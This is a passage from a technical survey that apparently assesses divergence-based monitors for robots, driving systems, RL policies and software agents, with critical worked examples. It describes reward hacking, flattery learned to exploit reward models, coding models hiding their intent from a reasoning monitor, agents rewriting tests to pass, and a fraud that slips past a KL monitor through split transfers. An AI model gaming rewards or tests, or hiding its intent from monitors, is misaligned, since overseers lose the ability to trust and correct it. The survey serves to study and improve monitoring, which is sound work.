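Two of the other reported numbers are ambiguous. Precision normally means the share of alarms that are correct, TP/(TP + FP), where TP counts true positives and FP false positives. Recall is the share of abnormal cases that the detector catches, TP/(TP + FN), where FN counts false negatives. Ramakrishna and colleagues describe both in the usual way but swap their formulas. This doesn't change the F1 score, which treats precision and recall alike. But they also report a minimum sensitivity of 96% across the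 rain and brightness scenes, and they measure sensitivity by recall. Depending on which definition their program used, the monitor either caught at least 96% of the abnormal images or was right in at least 96% of its alarms.

The same problem affects the new-road scene. The main score rose immediately, while the rain and brightness variables stayed below their thresholds, which correctly suggested a different cause. The reported precision of this diagnosis was 46%, compared with about 1% for rival detectors.

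A preliminary test on nuImages, a collection of real street photographs, used one ordinary sequence of 30 images and one unfamiliar sequence of 70. The monitor raised no false alarms on the ordinary sequence and flagged 65 of the 70 unfamiliar images. It missed the first five because the martingale took time to grow.

The second sequence was unfamiliar because it contained traffic or pedestrians but never both, whereas the training scenes had both. Most of it had almost no pedestrians. The monitor correctly flagged this as unusual, but a street with fewer people on it is hardly more dangerous.

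### Why a strange image can get a low score

The monitor flags only high scores, but the autoencoder's training doesn't ensure that an unfamiliar image gets one. The encoder is trained only on familiar images, so it can map an unfamiliar one anywhere, including close to μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the score is zero.

This is most likely when the encoder detects no familiar features. Suppose that for ordinary images a latent variable typically has μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, where the small σ indicates a precise estimate of some feature. The score is 2.31 nats. If mud then covers the lens, the encoder might return μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.9, which is close to the standard normal prior. The score falls to 0.03 nats, lower than for almost every calibration image, so the p-value is close to 1 and the monitor rates the muddy image as highly normal.

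Choosing informative variables can make this worse. A variable's average score on normal images is always at least as large as the information it carries about them. A more informative variable therefore has a higher minimum average score on normal images, which leaves more room for abnormal images to score below them. Ramakrishna and colleagues found that their informative variables stayed fairly close to the standard normal, which may have kept this room small but also limits how much the variables can reveal about an image.

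An engineer could flag unusually low scores as well as high ones, much as a typicality test does. This would catch the muddy lens, but not a strange image with an ordinary score. FIPER, developed four years later, doesn't rely on the assumption that an encoding near the standard normal is safe.

### Surprise about other road users

A self-driving car also has to notice when somebody else does something unexpected. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) applied four measures of surprise to recordings from cars run by their employer, the self-driving company Waymo. A learned model predicts where each road user will be at a series of future moments. Each prediction is a probability distribution over the routes a driver might take and their position along each route.

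Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence of the belief after an observation from the belief before it. In the Waymo version, the monitor computes the divergence of the model's new prediction from the one it made two seconds ago about the same future moment. The reference is therefore the model's earlier prediction, which changes constantly, rather than a fixed record of normal driving.

Comparing predictions can reveal a manoeuvre before the vehicle is far from its expected position. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes at 6 metres per second squared. After 0.2 seconds it is only 12 centimetres behind where it would have been at constant speed. If it keeps braking for another two seconds, it will be 14.5 metres behind. A model that recognises the braking can change its prediction while the gap is still small.

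The trouble with Bayesian surprise is that it counts all new information, including information that would surprise nobody. A driver signalling on a motorway might be about to change lanes or might have forgotten to switch the signal off. Both are plausible, but the divergence rises once it becomes clear which is happening. It also rises when new data only make the model's existing prediction more certain.

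Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called Antithesis. Let q be the old belief and p the new one. Antithesis adds up p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)] only for outcomes x that satisfy both of these conditions:

- The outcome used to be unlikely, in that log q(x) is below its average under q.
- The outcome has become more likely, so p(x) is greater than q(x).

Three invented examples show the effect.

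| What the model learns | Old belief | New belief | Bayesian surprise (nats) | Antithesis (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signalling car is staying in its lane | Stay 50%, change 50% | Stay 95%, change 5% | 0.49 | 0 |
| A car's position is more certain | Normal distribution | Same mean, half the standard deviation | 0.32 | 0 |
| The car ahead is braking hard | Brake 2%, continue 98% | Brake 90%, continue 10% | 3.20 | 3.43 |

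Antithesis is slightly higher than Bayesian surprise in the last case because it leaves out the negative term for continuing.

The researchers made a similar correction to surprisal. Even the most likely outcome has a surprisal above zero, and for a continuous quantity the value depends on the width of the bins. If a car's predicted position has a standard deviation of one metre, observing the car at its most likely position gives a surprisal of 0.96 nats with one-metre bins and 3.22 nats with ten-centimetre bins. Their alternative, Residual Information, needs no bins. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the highest predicted density and the density at the observed position. In this example, it is zero at the most likely position and 2 nats two metres away.

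This repair has a drawback that the Waymo study doesn't discuss. Residual Information compares densities at two different positions, so it depends on the choice of coordinates, as in Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density scores. Antithesis has the same weakness because its first condition also compares densities at different points, while Bayesian surprise doesn't depend on the coordinates. I don't expect this to matter much in practice for road positions measured in metres.

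### Two events from real traffic

The Waymo test used two recorded events: a car suddenly cutting in front of a vehicle in the next lane, and a car stopping abruptly during a right turn. Antithesis was zero more of the time than Bayesian surprise, as the researchers had hoped. Taking the old belief from further back in time made Antithesis peak higher and earlier, because the old and new beliefs had more time to diverge. Changing how far ahead the model predicted had no consistent effect.

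Dinparastdjadid and colleagues picked these events because they contained a surprising manoeuvre. They present the events as a demonstration and report no false-alarm or detection rate. To estimate either rate, someone would have to run the measures on many hours of ordinary driving.

They also distinguish surprise from danger. An unexpected stop on a parallel road doesn't matter to a driver who isn't on that road, and a planned overtaking manoeuvre can bring two cars close together without surprising either driver. They suggest that a traffic conflict should require both surprise and closeness in space and time, which could remove many false alarms. This definition would also exclude dangers that the model has learned to expect. If drivers routinely speed past a school, a model trained on that street will give another speeding driver a low surprise score.

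### A robot that keeps changing its plans

The self-consistency score described earlier comes from Sentinel, the monitor that Agia and colleagues built for robot policies. Like Bayesian surprise, it compares two predictions about the same moments, but these predictions are the robot's own plans. If D̂ⱼ is the estimated distance between the old and new plans at update j, the score after T updates is

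η_T = D̂₁ + D̂₂ + … + D̂_T

Adding up the distances reveals persistent hesitation even when no single update looks alarming. Suppose successful runs take 20 updates with a distance of about 0.05 at each, for a total of about 1, and the threshold is 1.15. A hesitant robot with a distance of 0.1 at each update crosses the threshold at the twelfth update.

The total also grows with time, so a robot that works slowly but steadily can cross the threshold just by taking longer than the successful runs did. Failed runs tend to last until the time limit, so their length may account for some of the failures that the monitor catches. Length can't account for all of them, because other scores added up in the same way did much worse in the tests.

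Conformal calibration limits the probability that the final score of a new successful run exceeds Sentinel's threshold. This guarantee extends to the whole run because the score adds up distances, which are never negative. The score never falls, so a run that crosses the threshold at any point also finishes above it.

The true KL divergence is never negative, but an estimate can be. Agia and colleagues estimate it with kernel densities fitted to batches of sampled plans. For example, if one batch has three plans at positions −1, 0 and 1, the other has three plans at 0, and the bandwidth is 1, the estimated divergence of the first batch from the second is −0.13 nats. A score that includes negative terms can cross the threshold and then fall back below it. Calibrating on the highest score in each run, instead of the final one, would restore the guarantee.

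The guarantee also requires enough calibration runs. The simulated tests used 50 successful runs per task, enough for a 5% false-alarm rate. The test on a real robot used ten, which can't guarantee a rate below 1 in 11, or 9.1%.

### Forward KL, reverse KL and MMD

In one simulated task, two robot arms had to close the three lids of a box within 24 seconds. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Agia and colleagues measured the distance between plans using KL divergence in both directions and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and compared these with other scores. The table combines results for familiar and unfamiliar boxes.

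| Score | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, D(new‖old) | 99% | 11% | 92% |
| Reverse KL, D(old‖new) | 93% | 4% | 95% |
| MMD between plans | 99% | 6% | 96% |
| Policy's training loss on its own plans | 100% | 9% | 94% |
| Distance in the policy's internal features | 94% | 30% | 78% |
| Spread of the current plans | 26% | 4% | 72% |

The two KL directions respond to different changes of plan. Suppose a robot has been considering both sides of an obstacle equally and then settles on the left, which is ordinary behaviour. With the two sides as categories, forward KL is ln 2 (0.69 nats), while reverse KL is infinite because the old plans include a route that the new ones have dropped. If the robot then goes back to considering both sides equally, the values swap. Forward KL therefore looks better suited to catching indecision. Smoothed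 density estimates make both values finite. In the box task, forward KL did catch more failures, but it also raised more false alarms.

I wouldn't choose a distance based on these differences. In another simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, both KL directions and MMD performed about equally well. Comparing whole distributions mattered more than the choice of distance. A simpler version measured the distance from the previous plan to the nearest newly sampled plan. In the box task, this version caught every failure but raised false alarms in 23% of successful runs, because two plans sampled from the same policy can differ by chance.

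In the block-pushing task, the monitor also caught more failures when the robot planned less often. It caught 95% when the robot carried out eight steps before planning again, 78% with four steps and 61% with two. Agia and colleagues attribute the drop to how little changes in two steps, which makes successive plans similar even when the run is going badly.

### Consistent but wrong

In a third simulated task, two arms had to cover an object with a cloth. When the object was somewhere unfamiliar, the policy usually released the cloth before reaching it. Successive plans agreed on this mistake, so the self-consistency scores missed most of the failures. KL in either direction caught 6% of them, and MMD caught 12%.

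If a policy predicts exactly the same mistake before and after each update, the true divergence is zero, so neither more samples nor a different threshold would help detect the mistake.

Sentinel's second detector covers such failures. It uses a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text) to judge from a video of the run and a description of the task whether the robot is making progress. In the cloth task, combining the two detectors raised the share of failures caught to 88%, with false alarms in 11% of successful runs. Nearly all of the improvement came from the vision-language model, which caught 85% by itself. Newer models would probably judge progress better than these 2024 ones, but the divergence in these failures would still be close to zero.

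In tests on a real robot pushing a chair under a table, reverse KL caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The vision-language model caught nine failures with no false alarms, and together they caught all ten with one false alarm. Because there were only ten failures, the 95% confidence interval for reverse KL's detection rate is wide, from 44% to 97%.

In all these tests, a failure means that the robot didn't finish its task. Leaving a box open counts as a failure even if nothing gets damaged, and closing it counts as a success even if a lid breaks. Agia and colleagues noticed this problem when they chose their calibration runs. They removed successful runs in which the robot behaved unacceptably, for example by moving jerkily, because the monitor would otherwise have learned to treat that behaviour as normal. So even here, people had to decide what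 behaviour was acceptable before the score could be useful.

### Reading the policy's internal features

A monitor can also use the policy's internal features instead of its plans. The comparison with internal features in the table above measured the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's encoding of the current scene and its encodings from successful runs. With unfamiliar boxes, it caught every failure but also raised an alarm in every successful run. Two detectors that used general-purpose image encoders had the same problem. All three were detecting that the box was unfamiliar, but the policy could often close unfamiliar boxes.

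This approach worked better on the block-pushing task, where the runs with unfamiliar encodings happened to be the ones that failed, and the internal features performed well. Whether such a monitor works therefore depends on how well the policy handles unfamiliar scenes. A policy that handled them better would lead to more false alarms.

FIPER's AND rule is meant to prevent such false alarms. FIPER also doesn't compare successive plans, so it can raise an alarm about a single uncertain plan, while Sentinel needs at least two.

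Among the other recent monitors, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* keeps the KL self-consistency score. *Robot-WATCHDOG* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* use changing thresholds, which would help with a total score that grows as the robot works. These monitors were tested on different robots and tasks, so their published detection rates can't be used to rank them.

### Hidden Markov models

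Some robots repeat the same few activities for months. In *HMMs for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Robots*, Azzalini, Castellini and colleagues (2020) studied drones that monitor water and a robot that assists elderly people at home. They described normal behaviour with a hidden Markov model (HMM), which assumes that the robot moves between unobserved states, each with its own distribution of sensor readings and its own probabilities of moving to the other states. An algorithm learns the model from nominal runs without needing labelled states.

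For the delivery robot, the states might be cruising, moving near people and waiting. A speed of zero is normal in the waiting state but very unusual in the cruising state. Like the rain example, this method scores behaviour given the conditions, but here the algorithm infers the conditions itself.

The monitor infers the most likely sequence of states from a window of recent readings. It picks the state that occurs most often, fits a Gaussian to the readings from that state, and computes the Hellinger distance between this Gaussian and the state's nominal distribution. If the robot spends most of the window cruising and a little of it near people, the score leaves out the readings taken near people, so the monitor could miss a short, dangerous episode.

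Azzalini and colleagues preferred Hellinger distance to KL divergence partly because it always lies between 0 and 1, which makes a threshold easier to choose and explain. They also wanted to compare a complete HMM of nominal behaviour with one of observed behaviour after a run, and the KL divergence between two HMMs has no simple formula. A published upper bound adds the differences in the readings to the differences in the transitions, but either part can be arbitrarily large and mask the other.

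Their own comparison combines two Hellinger distances for each state, one between the distributions of readings and one between the transition probabilities, so both parts stay on a fixed scale. It then averages over the states, weighting each by the share of time the nominal robot spends there in the long run. An engineer can look at the two parts separately to see whether the robot's readings or the order of its activities has changed. Like other averages over states, the comparison gives very little weight to a rare state such as emergency braking. As with other bounded distances, the score also barely increases when a large fault gets larger.

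The researchers report that their online monitor improved the area under the ROC curve by 6% over standard methods and could detect errors in the path and speed of the water drones. The usual HMM monitors they describe score the likelihood of recent readings, so we can't tell from the gain whether KL divergence would have done as well. The data came from real robots but were limited, with 11 recorded runs in one experiment and 149 in another.

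### Use in service

None of these four studies reports that an operator uses a KL score in regular service. Waymo comes closest, because its researchers tested Bayesian surprise on recordings from its cars. They mention measuring surprise on board and evaluating driving behaviour during development only as possible uses of the models. An operator could use such a score without reporting it publicly.

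The studies also leave some of the hardest questions about service unanswered, such as how many alarms a fleet produces in a normal month and what happens to a robot that stops in the road because of a false one. Answering these takes long periods of ordinary operation, and the longest test scene in CARLA lasted 50 seconds. Agia and colleagues applied the detectors to recorded robot runs, so an alarm never stopped a robot or called a person. In the CARLA test an alarm did change who was steering, but the replacement was an autopilot with privileged information.

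## Can divergence from a trusted reference reveal a misbehaving policy or software agent?

The robots in the previous section mostly failed because they met something their training hadn't prepared them for. A policy can also misbehave by doing exactly what its training rewarded. Designers of reinforcement-learning systems often can't measure what they want, so they reward a proxy that is easier to measure. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. If the delivery robot earned a reward for every minute without a near miss, it could get the maximum by parking in an empty yard all day.

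A score that compares an agent's actions with a trusted policy's might reveal misbehaviour that raises the proxy reward, because the score doesn't depend on the reward. Monitoring the proxy reward won't reveal this misbehaviour, because a rising reward looks like improvement.

### The Polynomaly benchmark

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built an early test of whether divergence from a trusted reference can reveal a misbehaving policy. They trained policies on nine proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, COVID response, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and tracked the true reward separately. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable. In four of those cases, it fell abruptly once the policy network reached a certain size.

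In one traffic simulation, the policy controls a few cars that have to merge onto a busy road. The designers want short commutes but reward a high average speed. Policies with small networks learn to merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Those with larger networks stop their own cars on the slip road. This raises the average speed, because the cars on the main road greatly outnumber the stopped ones, but it leaves the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

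Extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted this jump, so Pan and colleagues proposed treating it as an anomaly to detect. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, has 74 policies across five tasks, four on traffic and one on COVID. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with that of the others, and the team excluded ambiguous policies. The detector has no access to the true reward, but it is given a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network whose performance is acceptable but not the best.

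To score a policy, the researchers ran it several times and compared its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the states it reached, at every tenth step in the traffic simulation and every simulated day in the COVID simulation. They measured each difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the squared Hellinger distance, which are related to the KL divergence but distinct from it. They then took either the mean difference over the run or the range (the largest difference minus the smallest).

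| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, misweighted reward | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted reward | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
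| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The values are AUROCs. Pan and colleagues point out that every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and the detectors' lowest scores in the table are 45.2%, 55.4% and 57.1%. The mean Jensen–Shannon score did well on the bottleneck task, but it ranked COVID policies slightly worse than chance and was close to chance on the task with the cars stuck on the slip road.

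Even the good results come from very few policies. In the bottleneck task, nine problematic and three acceptable policies make 27 pairs, and the mean scores ranked 24 of them correctly. Random scores would do at least that well about 3% of the time, and the table contains fifteen results, any of which could have been lucky.

The researchers also report the best F1 score each detector could reach with any threshold. On the first merging task, all three detectors reached 0.824, the same score as flagging all ten policies. On two other tasks, the range score did no better than flagging every policy. These results give little support for using any of the detectors with a fixed threshold.

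The mean and the range respond to different kinds of misbehaviour. If a policy differs from the trusted one in a few critical states, it can have a low mean and a high range. The range is zero when the policy differs by the same amount in every state, however large the difference. An engineer who doesn't know which kind to expect could calculate both, though this would cause more false alarms.

The trusted policy is also a weaker reference in states it does not normally reach, because people have approved its behaviour only in the states it does. The monitor compares the two policies in states that the other policy reached. If the trusted policy never stops on the slip road, nobody has checked what it would do once stopped there.

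The label "problematic" also depends on the designers' values. In the COVID simulation, based on data from Austin, Texas, a policy can raise, lower or keep the current level of restrictions each day. The larger networks raised restrictions early, and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as misbehaviour because imposing strict rules when there are no visible signs of infection may be politically damaging. Divergence from the trusted policy can show that the timing of restrictions has changed, but not whether the political damage is worth accepting.

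### Comparing visited states as well as actions

A small change in a policy's actions can greatly change which states it visits. For example, a simplified version of the COVID task might have only two levels of restrictions. The trusted policy raises restrictions on 1% of days when they are low and lowers them on 9% of days when they are high, so in the long run it keeps them high 10% of the time. A second policy raises them on 5% of days when they are low and lowers them on 5% of days when they are high, so it keeps them high half the time.

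On any day, the two policies' action probabilities differ by only four percentage points. The average divergence between their actions is 0.026 nats, but the divergence between the states they visit is 0.51 nats, about 19 times as much. The daily action divergences add up to about 5 nats over 200 days, so a long record contains strong evidence of the change. But a detector that averages the daily divergences can still rank this policy below one with larger but harmless differences.

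A harmless difference between policies can produce a large divergence. Suppose two driving policies choose normally distributed accelerations with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second squared. Their means differ by 0.2 metres per second squared, and the sign of the difference switches every tenth of a second. The divergence between their actions is 8 nats at every step, but their average speeds never differ by more than 0.02 metres per second.

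The alternative is to compare occupancy measures, which give the share of time a policy spends in each combination of state and action. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two occupancy measures is the divergence between their state distributions plus the average divergence between their action distributions in the visited states. An action score omits the state term. When the delivery robot met more rain, this omission prevented false alarms, because the robot had no influence over the weather. But a policy does influence its own position and speed, or the level of restrictions, so omitting the state term can discard evidence of what the policy has done.

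In *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue for comparing policies by their occupancy measures, because a slight change of action in one state can be disastrous while a large change may do no harm. Two policies with the same occupancy measure also earn the same average reward, for any reward that depends only on states and actions. This applies to the true reward even if nobody can write it down.

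In their simulations, which included traffic, an epidemic and blood-glucose control, penalising the divergence between occupancy measures during training prevented reward hacking more effectively than penalising the divergence between actions. This is good evidence that the states a policy visits carry useful information. The results don't provide a detection or false-alarm rate, because the penalty changes how a policy develops, whereas a monitor has to classify a finished one.

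Occupancy measures are also harder to compare outside a simulator. The monitor can estimate an action divergence just by querying the trusted policy, but estimating the divergence between visited states requires running the trusted policy in similar conditions and collecting enough data from both policies. If the trusted robot made its deliveries in summer and the new one works in winter, the score will again partly reflect the difference in weather.

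### Divergence from a reference language model

For language models, the comparison with a trusted policy is already part of a common training method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy, so the language model can learn to exploit its errors. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. For a prompt x and response y, training maximises

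E[r(x, y)] − β D(π(· | x)‖π_ref(· | x))

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward model's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

A language model's divergence from its reference is much easier to estimate than a robot's. The model π and the reference π_ref both give an exact probability for each token, so the estimate needs no bins, neighbours or window. The developer samples responses from π, adds up log(π/π_ref) over the tokens in each one, and averages the sums to estimate the divergence per response. Longer responses tend to give larger sums, so a rise in the estimate may partly reflect the model becoming more verbose.

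Divergence from the reference can also serve as a warning sign during training. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, April 2026) describes tracking it as a default in foundational alignment work. The reward model learned from a limited set of responses, so its scores are less reliable on unfamiliar ones. If its scores and the divergence both rise, the language model may be moving toward responses that the reward model can't judge well. The language model may also just be learning the task, since useful training moves it away from its reference too.

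Wang and colleagues object that the total divergence alone cannot be used to tell what a change means. A model can exploit an error in the reward model through a feature, such as a flattering tone, that adds little to the total. They report that researchers have repeatedly seen severe over-optimisation of the reward model even under strict limits on the divergence.

The penalty for such a change can be smaller than the reward it brings. Suppose the reward model wrongly adds 0.5 points to any response that flatters the user, the reference model flatters in 1% of its responses, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1. If nothing else affects the reward, the training objective is highest when the model flatters in 60% of its responses, which gives a divergence of 2.1 nats. The penalty then subtracts 0.21 points on average and the extra flattery adds 0.29, so the model scores higher than it would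 by matching the reference.

Suppose a second model changes its wording slightly throughout a 300-token response, which adds 0.05 nats of divergence per token but doesn't change the meaning. Its total divergence is 15 nats, about seven times that of the model that flatters. A developer who ranked the two by total divergence would wrongly investigate the second model first.

The developer could count flattering responses separately. The reference model would flatter in one of every hundred responses, so twelve in a sample of only twenty would be unmistakable. But counting works only for habits that somebody has thought of. Wang and colleagues compare checking for known habits, such as excessive length, to a game of whack-a-mole, and prefer signals from inside the network. One such signal, which they credit to Miao and colleagues, is a sharp drop in the total size of the last layer's activations,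 relative to the reference model, when reward hacking occurs. This is still a comparison with a reference, but it requires access to the model's activations.

Training can also make divergence a less reliable warning. Because the training objective penalises divergence, training favours ways of exploiting the reward model that keep it low. Pan and colleagues expected the same problem with their detectors and called for detectors that still work when a policy is trained against them. Wang and colleagues describe a related result from Baker and colleagues, who monitored the written reasoning of coding models. When training took the monitor into account, the models learned to hide their intent and kept exploiting the tests. A score not used in training avoids this pressure, at least until developers use it to choose between models.

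### Testing the evaluator

Developers can also look for reward hacking by testing the evaluator that assigns the reward. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, change a response in controlled ways and measure how its score changes. If adding bullet points raises the score a lot and removing an important fact barely lowers it, a model can gain more from formatting than from accuracy. People check that the changes meant to be superficial preserve the response's meaning.

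On 1,200 language-model cases that people had annotated, the method had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, so about a quarter of its alarms were false and it missed about a fifth of the cases it should have flagged. Shihab and colleagues also report that its warnings came before the quality of responses declined. Unlike a divergence from a reference model, the test can show which superficial feature the evaluator rewards. But someone must design the changes, and the researchers found that these had to be adapted to each field.

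An earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), uses a KL threshold of 0.3 nats in one of its six detectors. That detector compares the ratio of proxy reward to true reward in the current run with the ratio in normal runs. It doesn't measure divergence from a reference policy, so the threshold is not a suggested one for the scores discussed above.

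The definition is also incomplete, because a KL divergence requires two distributions and the baseline is a single number, the median ratio from normal runs. The detector also needs the true reward, which Polynomaly does not provide because real-world designers may rarely or never observe it. Where the true reward is available, comparing it directly with the proxy would be simpler.

Another of the six detectors is closer to a behavioural anomaly score. It estimates from normal runs how likely each action is given the previous two, then flags runs whose actions are too surprising on average. Like any test for high average surprisal, it can miss behaviour that becomes more predictable. The same work includes an example of reward hacking in which a boat circles endlessly to collect checkpoints. If the boat's turns are common in normal racing, repeating them could make its actions less surprising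 on average than those of a boat that races as intended.

The six detectors together had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 runs labelled by three experts. The researchers chose the thresholds by cross-validation on the same runs. The later version attributes the same figures to the stress tests, on the same number of runs, but describes the method differently, so it is hard to tell which parts of the method produced the result. The figures therefore can't support the KL score in particular.

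### Monitoring the tools an agent calls

A software agent can pass a programming test by rewriting the test instead of fixing the code. Both approaches may involve opening a file, editing it and running a command, so they could produce the same distribution of tool calls. Wang and colleagues describe one alternative, from Deshpande and colleagues, in which a language model examines a group of honest and dishonest runs together. This method relies on the meaning of the actions, which a frequency count leaves out. Comparing runs exposed subtle cheating that assessments of single runs consistently missed.

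RiskGate, a design Marín and Chaudhary published in April 2026, uses both frequencies and rules about particular sequences. It computes D(p‖q) in bits separately for a window of 300 transaction outcomes and a window of 200 tool calls. An attacker who keeps one window looking normal may still disturb the other.

The reference combines a customer segment's record with the record of all segments. For tool calls, the two have equal weight when the segment has 300 observations, and the segment's own record counts for more after that. This makes the reference less noisy for a segment with little data, but behaviour unusual for that segment can look normal at first.

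To set each threshold, RiskGate simulates 5,000 windows from the reference and takes the score that 0.5% of them exceed. With two channels, the chance of a false alarm on either is at most 1% per evaluation, provided the simulation matches normal behaviour. In a worked example, Marín and Chaudhary give a threshold of 0.085 bits for the tool-call channel, which has three categories.

That threshold is more than twice what the stated method should produce. For three categories and 200 calls, the chi-squared approximation gives 0.038 bits at the 0.5% level, and every category is common enough for the approximation to work well. Chance variation among 5,000 simulated windows would move the threshold by about 0.001 bits. The formula gives 0.085 bits for ten categories, so the threshold may come from a longer list of tools. With only three categories, the monitor would raise a false alarm in about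 one window in 130,000 instead of one in 200, and would miss more genuine changes.

The reference in the example also comes from only 100 earlier operations, but RiskGate's simulation treats it as exact. Allowing for sampling error in the reference would raise the chi-squared threshold to about 0.115 bits, so a threshold of 0.085 bits would be too low and would give false alarms in about 2% of windows.

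A learning algorithm later adjusts the threshold, choosing among seven or eight settings according to the points each one earns. A setting earns 1.5 points for a correct alarm and 0.5 for correctly allowing normal behaviour, and loses 1 for a missed anomaly and 2 for a false alarm. Either mistake therefore leaves the system 2.5 points worse off than the correct decision, so an alarm is worthwhile only if an anomaly is more likely than not. Marín and Chaudhary describe the design as conservative, meaning that it accepts some false alarms to avoid missing a danger, but this rule isn't cautious when a missed fraud costs far more than a delayed payment.

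### The fraud that the KL score missed

The worked example follows the five transfers of $4,800 described at the start, each just below the $5,000 at which payments need a second person's approval. Before the attack, the agent had made 70 balance checks, 20 transfers and 10 account changes. After four fraudulent transfers, the tool-call score is 0.00184 bits, about 2% of the threshold. The chi-squared threshold is lower, at 0.038 bits, but the score would still have to be about 20 times as high to reach it.

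The attack is too small to raise the divergence noticeably in a window of 200 calls. A normal window contains about 41 transfers. If the other calls kept their usual proportions, it would take 71 transfers to exceed 0.085 bits and 61 to exceed 0.038. The fraud needs only five transfers, so no reasonable adjustment to the threshold would have caught it. Including each transfer's destination in the distribution might have caught it, but would require many more categories.

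A separate rule blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has already been sent. The rule applies when at least three transfers to the same destination are each below the approval limit but together exceed it. The third transfer already meets these conditions, and the example doesn't explain why the block comes two transfers later. The system may also require a risk score of at least 1.5, which the fifth transfer exceeds with 1.96.

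A business that pays three invoices of $2,000 to one supplier also meets the rule's three conditions, so the risk score would have to distinguish it from a fraudster. The rule also covers only a pattern that someone already knew about, whereas the KL score is meant to detect unknown ones. The two methods complement each other in principle, but in this example only the rule detects the fraud.

The second worked example has a similar result. An agent that screens loan applications gradually starts to block more applicants from a minority group. The KL score stays near 0.003 bits while the difference in blocking rates grows, and the system responds to that difference rather than to the score. The KL score doesn't raise an alarm in either example, so the two examples are better evidence for the need for other detectors than for the value of this one.

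The score should be more useful against a fault that changes many calls. Marín and Chaudhary cite an experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which agents got into loops that lasted nine days. If an agent filled the tool-call window with balance checks, its score would reach 0.54 bits, more than six times the threshold, so the alarm would come before the loop filled the window. A simple limit on repeated calls could also catch this, but it would miss a broad shift between tools without repetition.

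Marín and Chaudhary compared their design with all eleven failures that Shapira and colleagues documented. They rated its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one. They based these ratings on which component ought to respond and did not reproduce the failures. The two high ratings, for exhausted resources and denial of service, depend mainly on a separate emergency switch.

They also note that Rath, in a simulation of agents at work, independently chose KL divergence to detect changes in tool use. That both chose the same formula doesn't show that it detects the changes in time. In Rath's simulation, performance started to decline after a median of 73 interactions. If each interaction involves about one tool call, the decline would usually begin before RiskGate had filled its first window of 200 tool calls.

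RiskGate has not been tested empirically. Marín and Chaudhary say that they have not measured its detection rate, false-alarm rate or speed, and that their examples apply its equations to assumed numbers. They propose to reproduce the documented failures as automated attacks and compare RiskGate with simpler systems. That test would be more informative if it also ran the KL score alone, because a detection by the whole system could again come from a rule rather than from the score.

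None of the experiments above involved an agent that an AI laboratory had deployed. The use of KL divergence in training is well documented, but that doesn't establish that any laboratory uses it to monitor deployed agents. A laboratory might do so without publishing it. Outside engineers have no published false-alarm rates from normal operation to use as a starting point for a threshold.

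## Does a low score mean that the system is safe?

A low score limits how much the probability of a harmful event can have risen since engineers recorded the reference distribution. For rare events, which include most of the serious ones, this limit is too loose to show that the system is safe.

### How far can a rare event's probability rise?

Suppose a harmful event has probability δ under the reference and ε now. Merging categories can't increase the KL divergence, so an engineer can sort all behaviour into two categories, harmful and harmless, and get a lower limit on the full divergence:

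D(p‖q) ≥ ε ln(ε/δ) + (1 − ε) ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − δ)]

The right-hand side is the divergence between two biased coins. The two sides are equal when all other behaviour has kept its relative proportions.

Suppose the delivery robot used to drive at a pedestrian in one decision in a million and now does so in one in a thousand. At one decision a second, that is a change from about once every 12 days to once every 17 minutes. Yet the divergence can be as low as 0.0059 nats, a quarter of the 1% threshold for a window of 200 decisions. It can be this low because the logarithm of the thousandfold increase, 6.9, has a weight of only one in a thousand in the average.

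The next table shows how common an event could become while the true divergence stays at the threshold of 0.023 nats.

| Probability under the reference | Highest probability now | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 1.2 times |
| 5% | 10% | 2.1 times |
| 1% | 3.8% | 3.8 times |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 14 times |
| One in a million | 0.32% | 3,200 times |
| One in a billion | 0.17% | 1.7 million times |

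The score from a single window can be higher or lower than the true divergence. If driving at a pedestrian has its own category, one occurrence in a window of 200 decisions gives a score of about 0.038 nats and triggers the alarm. But if it happens once in a thousand decisions on average, 82% of windows contain no occurrence, and the alarm comes only after the robot has put someone in danger. If the event is recorded as an ordinary "go", the limit doesn't apply.

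Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler limit that holds for every recorded event A:

|p(A) − q(A)| ≤ √(D(p‖q)/2)

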